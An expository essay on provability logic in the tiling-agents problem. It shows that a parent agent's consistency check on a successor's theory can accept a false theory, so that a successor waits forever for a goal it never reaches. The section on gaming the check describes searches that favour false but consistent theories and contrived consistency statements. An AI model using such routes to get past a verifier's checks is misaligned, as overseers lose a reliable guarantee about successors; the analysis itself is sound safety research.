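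The world in this example is a program that the theory can define and run. Consistency does not show that the program matches the physical world. If the program's designers got the temperature of a reactor wrong, the successor may correctly prove that the simulated reactor never overheats even though the real one melts. The theory might also contain an axiom such as "the sensor is accurate" without defining the sensor as part of a computation. If that axiom is false, arithmetic gives the theory no way to refute it.

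### Why a deadline has to be a number

"The task is done by step 1,000,000" is a safe sentence because one can run the machine for a million steps and check. If the claim is false, basic arithmetic refutes it, so a theory that proved it would be inconsistent.

But a designer might describe the deadline without naming a number. Let R be the program from the last section that searches for a contradiction in PA, and suppose the goal is to finish the task by the step at which R halts. This goal is a Σ1 sentence, which says that R halts at some step s and the task is done by step s. If the machine waits for R to halt and does the task at that step, U proves that the machine meets its deadline. In fact R runs forever, so the deadline never arrives and the task is never done.

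In a model of U, the task is "done" when R halts, which happens at a step that no machine can reach. A deadline of 1,000,000 rules this out, because basic arithmetic proves that every number up to 1,000,000 is one of 0, 1, 2, ..., 1,000,000. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) uses a formal version of this fact to ensure that no nonstandard elements appear below a given number.

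The number need not be small or written out in full. A deadline of 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 also works, since a finite calculation turns this expression into an ordinary numeral. If a program halts at step 900, any theory containing basic arithmetic can prove this, so "the step at which the program halts" is as safe a deadline as "step 900". Such a description is unsafe when the program never halts, and a designer cannot always identify these programs.

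Making the goal conditional on R halting does not repair it. The sentence "if R halts, the task is done by then" is Π1, because a counterexample would be a step at which R has halted and the task is still not done. A consistent theory therefore cannot be wrong about it. But R never halts, so the sentence is true even of a machine that does nothing. Letting the successor choose its own deadline doesn't help either, because "there is some deadline by which the task is done" just means that the task is eventually done.

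### Licensing a successor with a Π1 goal

In the tiling agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, a successor with goal G may take an action b once it proves "if b, then G" in its theory T′. The parent cannot predict which proofs the successor will find, so it needs assurance that, for every action b, "if b, then G" is true whenever T′ proves it.

Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop shows that Con(T′) gives this assurance when G is Π1 and a finite calculation can settle whether the agent takes action b. The sentence "if b, then G" is then also Π1. If it is false, a finite calculation can show that the agent takes b and that G fails at some particular step.

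Suppose G is "the temperature never exceeds the limit", and the successor proves in T′ that opening a valve is compatible with G. If the successor opened the valve and the temperature then exceeded the limit at step 5,000, T′ would also prove that the limit was exceeded, so T′ would be inconsistent. The parent can reason this way and has a proof of Con(T′), so it can conclude that the successor's theorem is true without examining the successor's proof or knowing in advance that the successor would consider the valve.

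This fills the gap at step 5 of the licensing argument in the first section, where the parent had to infer "it is true" from "T′ proves it". Fallenstein combined the result with a sequence of theories, each proving the next one consistent, to obtain endless lines of successors for goals of this form.

### Comparing discounted utilities

Many agents compare how well different actions would turn out rather than satisfy a fixed constraint. In the suggester-verifier design, the target theorem compares the proposed action with the fallback. This theorem is not a Π1 sentence in general, but Fallenstein and Soares found a class of cases in which one can rewrite it as a Π1 sentence.

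They suppose that the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each future step t, and that it discounts later steps. Let u(t) be the expected utility at step t if the agent takes the proposed action, and v(t) the expected utility if it takes the fallback. The discount factor γ(t) is the weight the agent gives to step t, and the weights of all the steps add up to a finite total c. The target theorem is then

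γ(0)u(0) + γ(1)u(1) + … ≥ γ(0)v(0) + γ(1)v(1) + …

Both sides are infinite sums, so no finite calculation produces either of them exactly. But since utilities never exceed 1, the most that the proposed action can still earn after step M is the sum of the remaining weights. Call this sum R(M). Fallenstein and Soares show that the target theorem is equivalent to the following statement, in which both sums are finite. For all M and N,

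γ(0)u(0) + … + γ(M)u(M) + R(M) ≥ γ(0)v(0) + … + γ(N)v(N).

The left side is what the proposed action earns up to step M, plus the most it could earn afterwards. The right side is what the fallback earns up to step N, with nothing counted after that. If the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback, this comparison holds for every M and N, because the left side overstates the action's value and the right side understates the fallback's.

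If the proposed action is worse than the fallback, the right side will exceed the left once M and N are large enough. As M grows, R(M) shrinks towards zero and the left side falls towards the action's true value. As N grows, the right side rises towards the fallback's true value.

For instance, suppose the weights from step 0 onwards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The proposed action never earns anything, while the fallback earns 1 at every step from step 3 onwards. By the end of step 3, the proposed action has earned nothing and could still earn at most 1/16. By the end of step 4, the fallback has earned 1/16 + 1/32, which is more. So M = 3 and N = 4 refute the claim that the proposed action is at least as good.

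The rewritten statement is Π1 only if a program can carry out each comparison exactly, so Fallenstein and Soares require the utilities, the discount factors and the total c to be rational numbers that a program can compute. A program can then compute the infinite sum R(M) exactly, as c minus the sum of the weights up to step M. Under these conditions, an agent that can prove its successor's theory consistent can also prove that the successor will never accept an action worse than its fallback.

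The guarantee covers proofs that one action is at least as good as another, but not proofs that it is strictly better. Showing that an action is strictly better requires showing that, after some finite time, its lead is too large for the other to make up. The claim that such a time exists is a Σ1 sentence, so a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false. Suppose an action earns 1 at the step when R halts and nothing at any other step, while the fallback never earns anything. U proves that the action is strictly better, but in fact neither earns anything. The successor loses nothing by choosing the action, but it doesn't gain what it expected.

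The rewriting also depends on the discount. If an agent cares whether a button is pressed but not when, the utility still at stake doesn't shrink as time passes. No length of time without a press is a counterexample to the claim that someone will eventually press the button.

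## A successor that passes the check and never reaches its goal

Suppose an agent's goal is that a certain button be pressed at some time. The parent reasons in PA + Con(PA), and the candidate successor reasons in U. Both theories describe the successor's hardware as running forever with unlimited memory. The goal is expressed by the Σ1 sentence "at some step, something presses the button", so U could be consistent and still be wrong about it.

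Fallenstein and Soares used the button to illustrate a different problem, the procrastination paradox. The example combining the button with U is derived from standard results in logic, not taken from the tiling-agent literature.

### The parent's proof that U is consistent

To license the successor, the parent has to prove Con(U). It can do so with a version of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states that, for any sentence B, if PA proves "if PA proves B, then B", then PA proves B. The proof of Con(U) has five steps.

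1. Let B be 0 = 1, so that "if PA proves B, then B" is equivalent to Con(PA).
2. The theorem then becomes "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1".
3. The parent has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it knows that PA does not prove 0 = 1. It concludes that PA does not prove Con(PA).
4. U is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), so a contradiction in U would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA.
5. There is no such proof, so U is consistent.

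Only step 3 uses anything beyond PA. PA proves that Con(PA) and Con(U) are equivalent. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Provability Logic*, gives this equivalence as ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, where □ means "the theory proves" and ⊥ is a contradiction. For PA, the left side means that PA is consistent, and the right side means that PA does not prove its own consistency, which is equivalent to U being consistent.

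So if a parent's theory contains PA and the parent can license a successor that reasons in PA, the parent can also license one that reasons in U. Strengthening the parent's theory can't make the consistency check accept PA and reject U.

The parent's extra axiom contradicts U's, but the check does not ask whether the two theories agree, although a stricter check could.

### A plan that works only in U

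The successor considers connecting the button to R, the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, so that R presses the button if it finds one, and then doing nothing else. U proves that R finds a contradiction and halts, so it also proves that this plan works. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design, an agent needs only such a proof before it acts, so the successor may start R. It could also prove that pressing the button immediately would work, but the rule doesn't rank one action above the other.

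The same thing can happen in the suggester-verifier design, where the agent needs a proof that its action is at least as good as a fallback. Suppose the fallback is to press the button now, and a press is worth 1 whenever it happens. U proves that starting R is also worth 1, so the verifier accepts it. But R never finds a contradiction, so starting it is worth 0, and the successor has given up a fallback that would have succeeded. If pressing the button directly reduced the successor's payoff by 0.01 and a press by R did not, U would prove that starting R was strictly better.

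At every later step, U still proves that R will press the button, so the successor can justify waiting again. Neither the successor nor R ever presses the button.

The parent's axioms imply that R never halts, so it could have proved that this plan would fail. It didn't consider the plan because the point of delegating is to avoid examining the successor's plans one by one.

A parent that followed Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original rule would have needed a proof that building the successor leads to a press. Con(U) does not provide one, because it guarantees only that U's Π1 theorems are true. For the plan with R, the parent can prove that U's conclusion is false. The successor still passes the consistency check, because the check requires a proof that the successor's axioms are consistent instead of a proof about the goal.

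### Why waiting never corrects the mistake

After any number of steps, R has found no contradiction, which is compatible with the claim that it will find one later. U also predicts the record of the run correctly, since it proves, for each number n, that R has not halted by step n. The successor therefore never observes anything that contradicts its theory.

Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, calls U the "self-hating theory" and imagines asking to see its supposed proof that PA is inconsistent. In U, the proof has a code number, X, which must be greater than 10 to the power 500,000 because one could check every smaller number and find that none works. The same goes for any other number. Similarly, the successor correctly predicts that R will not press the button by any given date, but it also predicts that R will press it eventually.

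In discussing Turing's halting problem, Aaronson asks when to give up on a program that has not halted. For R, there is a definite point, but it cannot be identified within PA or U. The lecture defines the Busy Beaver number BB(k) as the largest number of steps that a k-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting, counting only machines that halt. If R is a k-state machine started on a blank tape and is still running after BB(k) steps, it will run forever.

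Using this fact requires knowing that BB(k) is at most some particular number m. PA cannot prove this for any m. If it could, it could also prove that R runs for more than m steps and therefore never halts, which would prove Con(PA). For every m, U proves that R halts only after step m, and therefore that BB(k) is greater than m, so the successor never concludes that it is time to give up.

A human observer would see the same record as the successor. The observer would expect R to run forever because they believe PA is consistent, and that belief doesn't come from watching R. Telling the successor that PA is consistent wouldn't help, because U refutes that claim. An agent that thought R would likely halt might lower its estimate as the search went on. But this successor has it as an axiom that R halts, and it acts on proofs, so a long wait gives it no reason to change course.

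### What the successor does when it vets others

Suppose the successor applies the same consistency check before building a successor of its own. No published source seems to work through this case, but the outcome follows from a short argument.

U proves its own inconsistency by an argument that a blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) sets out for a similar theory. The same argument applies to other theories. Let T′ be any theory that U can prove contains PA. A contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in T′, so U proves ¬Con(T′). Since U is consistent, it does not also prove Con(T′), and the successor cannot license T′.

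This rules out PA, the parent's theory and U itself. It also rules out ZFC, which contains PA once one translates statements about numbers into statements about sets.

The successor cannot license a theory T′ that contains PA, even if U does not prove that T′ contains PA. Con(T′) is a Π1 sentence, and PA proves every Π1 sentence that U proves. If U proved Con(T′), PA would prove it too, and so would T′, which would make T′ inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Con(T′) would then be a false Π1 sentence, which U cannot prove because U is consistent.

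For the same reason, an agent reasoning in U can license exactly the theories that an agent reasoning in PA can. Both can license some weaker theories, such as Robinson arithmetic, or PA with induction restricted to sufficiently simple properties. But U proves all stronger theories inconsistent, while PA leaves their consistency open. If the agents also had a rule to shut down any machine whose theory they had proved inconsistent, the successor would have grounds to shut down both its parent and itself.

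A successor that applies a different rule can also be too lenient. The online post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy model in which a program must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. One natural rule is to accept a program only if PA proves that it is a winner. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses this model and notes that such a rule is reliable only if the theory used for the proofs is sound.

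The rule can fail if an agent uses it with U in place of PA. For example, a program could reject every proposed successor and, when offered chocolate, run R and say yes if R halts. U proves that this program is a winner, so the agent would accept it, but the program would never answer the question about chocolate.

### The same successor with a prohibition or a deadline

Suppose the parent and the successor keep the same theories, but the goal is now that nothing ever presses the button, a Π1 sentence. Connecting R to the button would be harmless, because R never halts. But U proves that R would press the button, so the successor cannot justify connecting it. U's false axiom makes the successor reject this safe action, but cannot make the successor accept a dangerous one, because U proves no false Π1 sentence.

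With a numerical deadline, the false axiom makes no difference. Suppose the goal is to press the button by step 1,000,000. U proves that R will not have halted by then, and therefore that waiting for R would fail. It also proves that pressing the button now would succeed. The successor therefore cannot wait for R, but it can justify pressing the button itself, as an agent reasoning in PA would.

Discounting helps in a similar way. Suppose a press is worth 1 now and loses half its value with each step of delay. U proves that R halts after step 20, and therefore that a press by R would be worth less than a millionth. The successor then cannot justify starting R if its fallback is to press now, but it still can if its fallback is to do nothing, since R's true value of 0 is at least as good as the fallback's. In that second case, the successor still never presses the button.

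### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares used the button in the "procrastination paradox" to show that an agent can also fail by trusting its successors too much. Their agent can press the button now or do nothing, in which case its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

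In the formal version, the agent has a theory T that includes the soundness schema for T itself. The fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth, and that choice will be either to press or to take an action proven in T to be at least as good as pressing. The schema lets the agent conclude from such a proof that the action is in fact at least as good. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1, so the agent can justify it.

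By Gödel's theorem, this T is inconsistent, so it proves everything anyway. But the informal argument requires only enough trust in the next version's reasoning. According to Fallenstein and Soares, variants of this argument also show that two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle fail, including one that replaces proofs with probabilities.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives another version that uses a reflective oracle instead of proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in a line has to press the button unless the oracle assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. If the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were less than 1, the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would also be less than 1. Agent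 5 would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to every agent, so the oracle must always assign probability 1 to a press by that agent or a later one. But this can hold even if no agent ever presses the button, because each one may rely on those after it.

A comment on the post compares this to an induction without a base case. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the same gap with a mathematician who proves a theorem by relying on her advisor's proof, which relies on her advisor's own advisor's proof, and so on without end. Everyone in the chain claims to have a proof, but nobody has proved the theorem independently.

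The failure with U comes from the false axiom it started with, not from such a chain. The successor relies on R rather than on a later agent, and U proves its own inconsistency, so the successor can hardly be said to trust its own reasoning too much. The two failures therefore need different remedies. A last agent that knows it is the last resolves the procrastination paradox, because it has nobody to rely on and presses the button. Shortening the line of agents does not help with U, because that failure needs only one successor.

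Removing trust also resolves the paradox. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot prove that its next version's conclusions are true, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. For U, the remedy is to remove the false axiom. A successor reasoning in PA cannot prove that R halts, so it cannot justify waiting for R.

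Too much trust can still lead to false theories, since no program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next. Too much trust can also do harm when the agent's theory is sound. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* considers a program X that accepts a program Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X ends up accepting every program.

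1. Suppose PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Then X accepts Y.
2. If Y is a winner, the sentence in quotation marks is true. If Y is not a winner, X has accepted a loser and so is not a winner either, which makes the sentence true as well.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that the sentence is true if PA proves it.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence, so X accepts Y.

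PA has no false axiom here, but the rule fails because it lets X assume that X is a winner when deciding which programs to accept.

Some readers of the reflective-oracle post doubted that endless deferral could happen in real life, and one pointed out that many reasoning systems fail on infinite problems. Someone replied that a person can see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete.

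The same doubt applies to the example with U, because no real machine runs forever. If the successor's theory included a numerical limit on the machine's life, U would prove that R could not press the button in time. But if the theory describes the machine as running forever and the real machine breaks down after ten years, the successor will spend those ten years waiting for R.

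## How the check can be gamed

In the button example, the parent happened to consider U as a candidate. An agent looking for a better successor would more likely generate many candidate theories, discard those it cannot prove consistent, and keep whichever scores best on some further measure. False theories can have an advantage, depending on the measure. If candidates only need to pass the check, the search can stop at a weak true theory without ever trying a false axiom.

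### The check accepts both of two opposite axioms

A parent that reasons in ZFC can prove that PA + Con(PA) and U, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), are each consistent. Both theories pass the check, although their extra axioms contradict each other. A weaker parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can prove that U is consistent but can't prove that its own theory is, so it accepts the false successor and rejects the true one.

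A search can repeatedly face a choice between a sentence and its negation when adding either one would keep the theory consistent. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, every consistent theory of the kind discussed here leaves some sentence undecided. Adding either that sentence or its negation gives a consistent theory, which leaves a further sentence undecided, so the step can be repeated. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies a version of the Gödel–Rosser theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Starting from PA, ten rounds produce 1,024 consistent theories and twenty produce more than a million, but in each case only one of the theories has no false axiom.

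If the process never stops, each infinite sequence of choices gives a consistent theory, because a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms and so would have appeared at some finite stage. Each of these theories extends to a complete consistent one, which proves or refutes every sentence. Different sequences of choices disagree about some sentence, so they lead to different complete theories. There are as many sequences as infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain all of those. PA therefore has uncountably many complete consistent extensions. Only one of them, the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, is true.

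No program can list the axioms of a complete extension, so none of these theories could be a successor's theory. The count also doesn't give a probability, since it doesn't show which axioms a search would try first. The argument applies to a search that rewards theories for settling more questions and has no evidence about which answers are true. If such a search settles ten questions by coin toss, adding each answer as an axiom, the resulting theory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being sound. Adding more axioms later can't correct a false one, because it never removes a theorem.

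A parent can sometimes do better than tossing a coin. If it knows that a theory leaves a Π1 sentence undecided, it can conclude that the sentence is true, because a counterexample would have refuted it. The consistency check doesn't use this reasoning, which also doesn't extend to more complicated sentences.

Saitou and Noguchi also verified that any two consistent theories of this kind have the same pattern of implications between sentences. If provably equivalent sentences are counted as one, the sentences of PA + Con(PA) can be paired one-to-one with those of U so that one sentence implies another in the first theory exactly when their partners do in the second. Partners can differ in meaning, so an examiner could not tell from the pattern alone which theory was false.

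### Extra axioms license extra actions

Adding axioms to a theory never removes a proof, so an agent with more axioms can justify at least as many actions. A search might favor theories that justify more actions. For example, its designer might notice that successors often take the fallback because they cannot prove anything else acceptable, and so might prefer theories whose successors do so less often. An inconsistent theory would score highest, but the check removes those, so the search would favor the most permissive consistent theories.

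For a Σ1 goal, a theory can permit more actions than PA only by proving false sentences. Suppose the goal G is that something eventually presses the button, and the agent may take an action b once it proves "if b, then G". If a finite calculation settles whether the agent takes b, then "if b, then G" is also a Σ1 sentence.

1. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If "if b, then G" is true, PA therefore already proves it.
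2. A sound theory proves only true sentences, so a sound extension of PA proves no sentence of this form that PA does not.
3. If an extension of PA licenses an action that PA does not, it has therefore proved a false sentence. The agent takes the action, and nothing ever presses the button.

The most direct way to gain permissions is to add G as an axiom. The theory then proves "if b, then G" for every b, so the agent may do anything, including doing nothing. If G is true, the axiom is redundant. If G is false but the original theory cannot refute it, the enlarged theory is consistent and more permissive. The axiom ¬Con(PA) has nearly the same effect if someone has already connected the button to R, the program that searches for a contradiction in PA. The agent may then take any action that leaves R running.

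Permissiveness does no such harm for a Π1 goal, because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. Adding Con(PA) to PA may license new actions, but they all respect the constraint. U, which adds ¬Con(PA) instead, licenses no new actions because it proves the same Π1 sentences as PA. A search that rewarded permissiveness only for Π1 goals would therefore not favor U over PA.

If the goal is that every request eventually gets an answer, adding an axiom can let an agent justify new actions whether the axiom is true or false. The Paris–Harrington principle, a strengthened form of a theorem about patterns in colourings, is a true example. It states that for any three numbers m, n and c there is a number N large enough to guarantee a certain pattern. A program can test whether a given N is large enough. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), the principle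 is true and PA proves each particular instance, but PA cannot prove the principle itself. Suppose a machine receives requests consisting of m, n and c, and searches for a suitable N. For each request, PA can prove that the machine will answer it. To prove that the machine will answer all requests, an agent needs something beyond PA, such as the principle.

Whenever a search rewards theorems about what eventually happens, some false theory does better than any given sound one. Let T be the best sound theory found so far. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬Con(T) is consistent, and any parent that contains PA and can prove Con(T) can prove this. The new theory licenses everything that T licenses. It also proves that a search for a contradiction in T will halt, so it licenses plans that rely on that. A score based only on the number of licensed actions does not penalise an axiom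 like ¬Con(T), even if it looks artificial.

This argument assumes that the search scores successors by what they can justify, not by what they achieve. Scoring them by achievement would help only to a limited extent, because when a goal has no deadline, a plan that will never succeed looks the same as one that has not succeeded yet.

### False axioms can shorten proofs of true theorems

Rewarding successors for proving true theorems quickly would not weed out false theories such as U, and could even favor them. Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U's shortest proof of a theorem of PA is never longer than PA's, and for some theorems it is enormously shorter.

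Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed how large the difference can be. Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, states their theorem in terms of the number of symbols in a proof. Let L(T, φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ in a theory T, and let α be a possible new axiom. Suppose that T + ¬α is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. Then there is no computable function f such that

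L(T, φ) ≤ f(L(T + α, φ))

for every theorem φ of T. In other words, no computable function limits how much longer T's proofs can be.

To apply this to U, let T be PA and let α be ¬Con(PA). Then T + α is U, and T + ¬α is PA + Con(PA). If PA is sound, then PA + Con(PA) is also sound and therefore consistent. By a theorem of Alonzo Church, every consistent theory containing basic arithmetic is undecidable, so the condition holds. For example, for some n, a theorem of PA has a proof of n symbols in U, but its shortest proof in PA has more than 2^n symbols.

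The proof of the theorem uses sentences of the form "α or ψ".

1. T + α proves "α or ψ" in a few lines for any ψ, because α is an axiom.
2. T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T + ¬α proves ψ.
3. Suppose a computable function f did limit the length of T's proofs. To find out whether T + ¬α proves ψ, one could calculate the greatest length that T's shortest proof of "α or ψ" could have, and then check every proof in T up to that length.
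4. This procedure would make T + ¬α decidable, contrary to the assumption.

A sentence adapted from Saitou and Noguchi gives a specific example. Let γ be a self-referential sentence that means "PA + Con(PA) has no proof of γ with a code number below 2^(2^65536)". γ is true, because such a proof would make γ false, and PA + Con(PA) is sound, so it proves no false sentences. PA can prove γ by checking every number below that bound, but the proof is far too long for anyone to write down.

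U proves the sentence "PA is inconsistent or γ" in a few lines from the axiom ¬Con(PA). PA has no short proof of this sentence, because adding the axiom Con(PA) to a short proof would give a short proof of γ in PA + Con(PA). With the coding that Saitou and Noguchi use, every proof of it in PA has at least about 2^65536 symbols. The sentence is true because γ is true, but U's proof relies on the false claim that PA is inconsistent. U would still get full marks on a score based on speed and correctness.

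True axioms also shorten proofs, so shorter proofs are no evidence that a new axiom is true. The theorem also applies if α is Con(PA), because T + ¬α is then U, which is consistent and therefore undecidable. More generally, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes it as well known that a stronger theory has much shorter proofs of some of the theorems it shares with a weaker one.

An examiner might try to keep only those theorems of U that PA also proves. Carl shows that no program can make this selection in general. If a program could, it could also list every proof in U of at most n symbols, select the conclusions that PA also proves, and search for a proof of each in PA. The length of the longest proof found would give a computable limit of the kind that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski ruled out. The same argument shows that no program can determine which theorems of ZFC need the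 axiom of choice. The examiner could require a proof in PA, but U would then lose its advantage in speed.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable sentences exist, and a realistic set of test problems might not include any. A shorter proof is also not always quicker to find, because an extra axiom adds dead ends to the search. But even without shorter proofs, U can prove every theorem of PA. A test would count against U only if it included a question that U gets wrong, such as whether R halts, and the examiner knew the answer. An examiner who reasons in PA cannot settle whether R halts.

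These searches illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The designer wants soundness but measures consistency. For Π1 claims the two agree exactly, so however hard a search selects among consistent theories, it will never find one that proves a false Π1 sentence. But a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 or more complicated sentences, and a search that rewards permissiveness about such claims selects theories that do.

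### Choosing how to describe the axioms

So far, every theory that passed the check was consistent. An inconsistent theory can pass if the search also chooses how to express consistency. The sentence Con(T′) contains one formula that describes the axioms of T′ and another that defines what counts as a proof from them. Changing either formula can make the sentence easier to prove without changing the successor's actual axioms.

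Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) gives a description of PA's axioms under which PA proves its own consistency. Under this description, an axiom of PA is "approved" if it and all the axioms before it, in order of code number, are jointly consistent. Since PA is consistent, the approved axioms are exactly the axioms of PA. PA can confirm this for each particular axiom, because it proves that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent. PA also proves that the approved axioms as a whole are consistent.

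1. Suppose that a contradiction followed from the approved axioms.
2. Its proof would use finitely many of them. Let x be the last one in the list.
3. Since x is approved, the axioms up to and including x are consistent.
4. But those include every axiom in the proof, so they would also be inconsistent, which is impossible.

Suppose a club defines its rulebook as "the rules on this list, up to the first conflict". The rulebook contains no conflicts by definition, but the list might. PA can likewise prove its axioms consistent if they are defined as the axioms listed before the first conflict. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA cannot prove that this definition includes all of its axioms. Such a proof would give a proof of Con(PA).

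The argument works for any list of axioms that a program can produce, even an inconsistent one. Suppose a candidate's billionth axiom is 0 = 1 and the earlier axioms are consistent. The approved part of the list ends just before that axiom, and PA proves that part consistent. But the successor would reason from the whole list, so it could justify any action. The check would therefore accept inconsistent theories if candidates could supply their own descriptions.

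Changing the definition of a proof can have the same effect. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) describes Andrzej Mostowski's example of a definition that excludes any proof ending in a particular contradiction. Under this definition, that contradiction trivially has no proof.

Rosser's definition is less obviously rigged. A Rosser proof of a sentence is an ordinary proof with a smaller code number than any proof of the sentence's negation. In a consistent theory, every ordinary proof meets this condition. If an ordinary proof of 0 ≠ 1 has code number m, then a Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code number below m. There are only finitely many such numbers, so PA can prove case by case that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. But the same argument works for an inconsistent theory if all its proofs of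 0 = 1 have code numbers above m.

A Rosser consistency proof therefore gives the parent no assurance even about Π1 goals. The earlier argument that a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence relied on the theory proving every true Σ1 sentence, and the parent has to be able to prove this about the successor's theory. Kurahashi shows that for Rosser proofs, a theory cannot prove the corresponding fact about itself for every Σ1 sentence. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) explains that whether a sentence counts as a consistency statement depends on the choice of provability predicate, the formula that expresses "the theory proves this sentence".

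To block these tricks, the checker has to decide in advance how to write Con(T′). The candidate should supply only a program that lists its axioms, and the successor must use exactly those axioms. The checker can then define an axiom as "a sentence that this program eventually lists" and use that with a standard definition of proof. Feferman's contrived description does not have this form, because approving an axiom requires knowing that no contradiction ever follows from the axioms so far. Mostowski's and Rosser's tricks work even with an accurate list of axioms, so the checker has to fix the definition of proof as well. U still passes when the description of the axioms and the definition of proof are both standard.

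In their work on sequences of theories, Łełyk and Walsh similarly identify each theory with a formula that defines its axioms, so two different descriptions of the same axioms count as two theories.

In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls that in the years after 1957 Georg Kreisel kept criticising unnatural consistency statements and calling for an account of "canonical" presentations of theories. Feferman offered one in the 1980s, based on the explicit rules people use to build formulas and proofs. He also found that, assuming PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, Gödel's theorem holds for any description of the axioms, however contrived, if a fixed finite part of PA can confirm which sentences are axioms. His own contrived description fails this requirement because confirming later axioms takes more and more of PA.

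## Consistent but false theories built in good faith

One could object that U is contrived, since nobody who wanted to do arithmetic would adopt the axiom ¬Con(PA). Meadows (2025), in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, treats the set-theoretic counterpart, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), as a classic example of an unnatural theory. An automated search might still find such theories, but a designer choosing a theory by hand could perhaps avoid them by keeping to theories that mathematicians already use, which seem to be much better behaved than theories in general.

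### How natural theories line up

Logicians compare theories by consistency strength. A theory T is at least as strong as a theory S if a fixed base theory, such as PA, proves that if T is consistent, so is S. Some pairs of theories are incomparable, because the base theory proves the implication in neither direction, and some sequences of theories get weaker forever. Walsh (2021) says in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that all the known examples came from self-reference and other logical tricks.

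Among the theories that arise in mathematical practice, any two seem to be comparable in consistency strength, and no sequence seems to get weaker forever. These theories range from weak fragments of arithmetic to ZFC with large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Hamkins (2025) explains why this pattern is surprising in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*. Measurable cardinals come from measure theory, Ramsey cardinals from graph colouring and compact cardinals from infinitary logic, so there is no obvious reason for them to fall into a single line. The set theorist John Steel conjectures that all natural extensions of ZFC fall into such a line. Peter Koellner makes a similar claim, using a closely related ordering, about theories that "arise in nature".

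This pattern would not exclude U. PA proves that U is consistent if PA is, so U and PA have the same strength and share a place in the line. Natural theories can also share a place and contradict each other. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC gives a theory with the same strength as ZFC.

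Steel also claims, in a passage that Walsh quotes, that for any two natural theories, the arithmetical theorems of one include those of the other. If he is right, two natural theories cannot disagree about an arithmetical sentence the way PA + Con(PA) and U do, with one proving it and the other refuting it.

Agreement of this kind would be some evidence of truth, because the theories come from projects with different motivations. But it would not be proof, since a sequence of false theories can agree in the same way. Let S₀ be PA + ¬Con(ZFC), and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus Con(Sₙ). If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). This theory proves that the axioms of S₀ are true of the natural numbers, and therefore that S₀ is consistent. The axioms of S₁ are then true as well, and the same argument applies to each later theory. A contradiction in any Sₙ would therefore give a contradiction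 in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), so every Sₙ is consistent. The theories get stronger at each step and never disagree, but they all contain the false axiom ¬Con(ZFC).

None of these theories is natural, so they are not counterexamples to Steel's claim. They do show that if natural theories are true, their being linearly ordered is not the reason.

### Are there natural exceptions?

Hamkins argues that even the way theories line up by strength is partly an illusion. Some of his exceptions are statements of familiar kinds, such as "this set of polygonal tiles can cover the plane" or "this cell in the Game of Life will eventually come alive". He proves that for some pairs of tile sets, adding the tiling statement for one set or the other to PA gives two theories of incomparable strength. But the tiles in his proof encode a program that searches for proofs about its own behaviour, and Hamkins acknowledges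 that a natural kind of problem can have unnatural instances.

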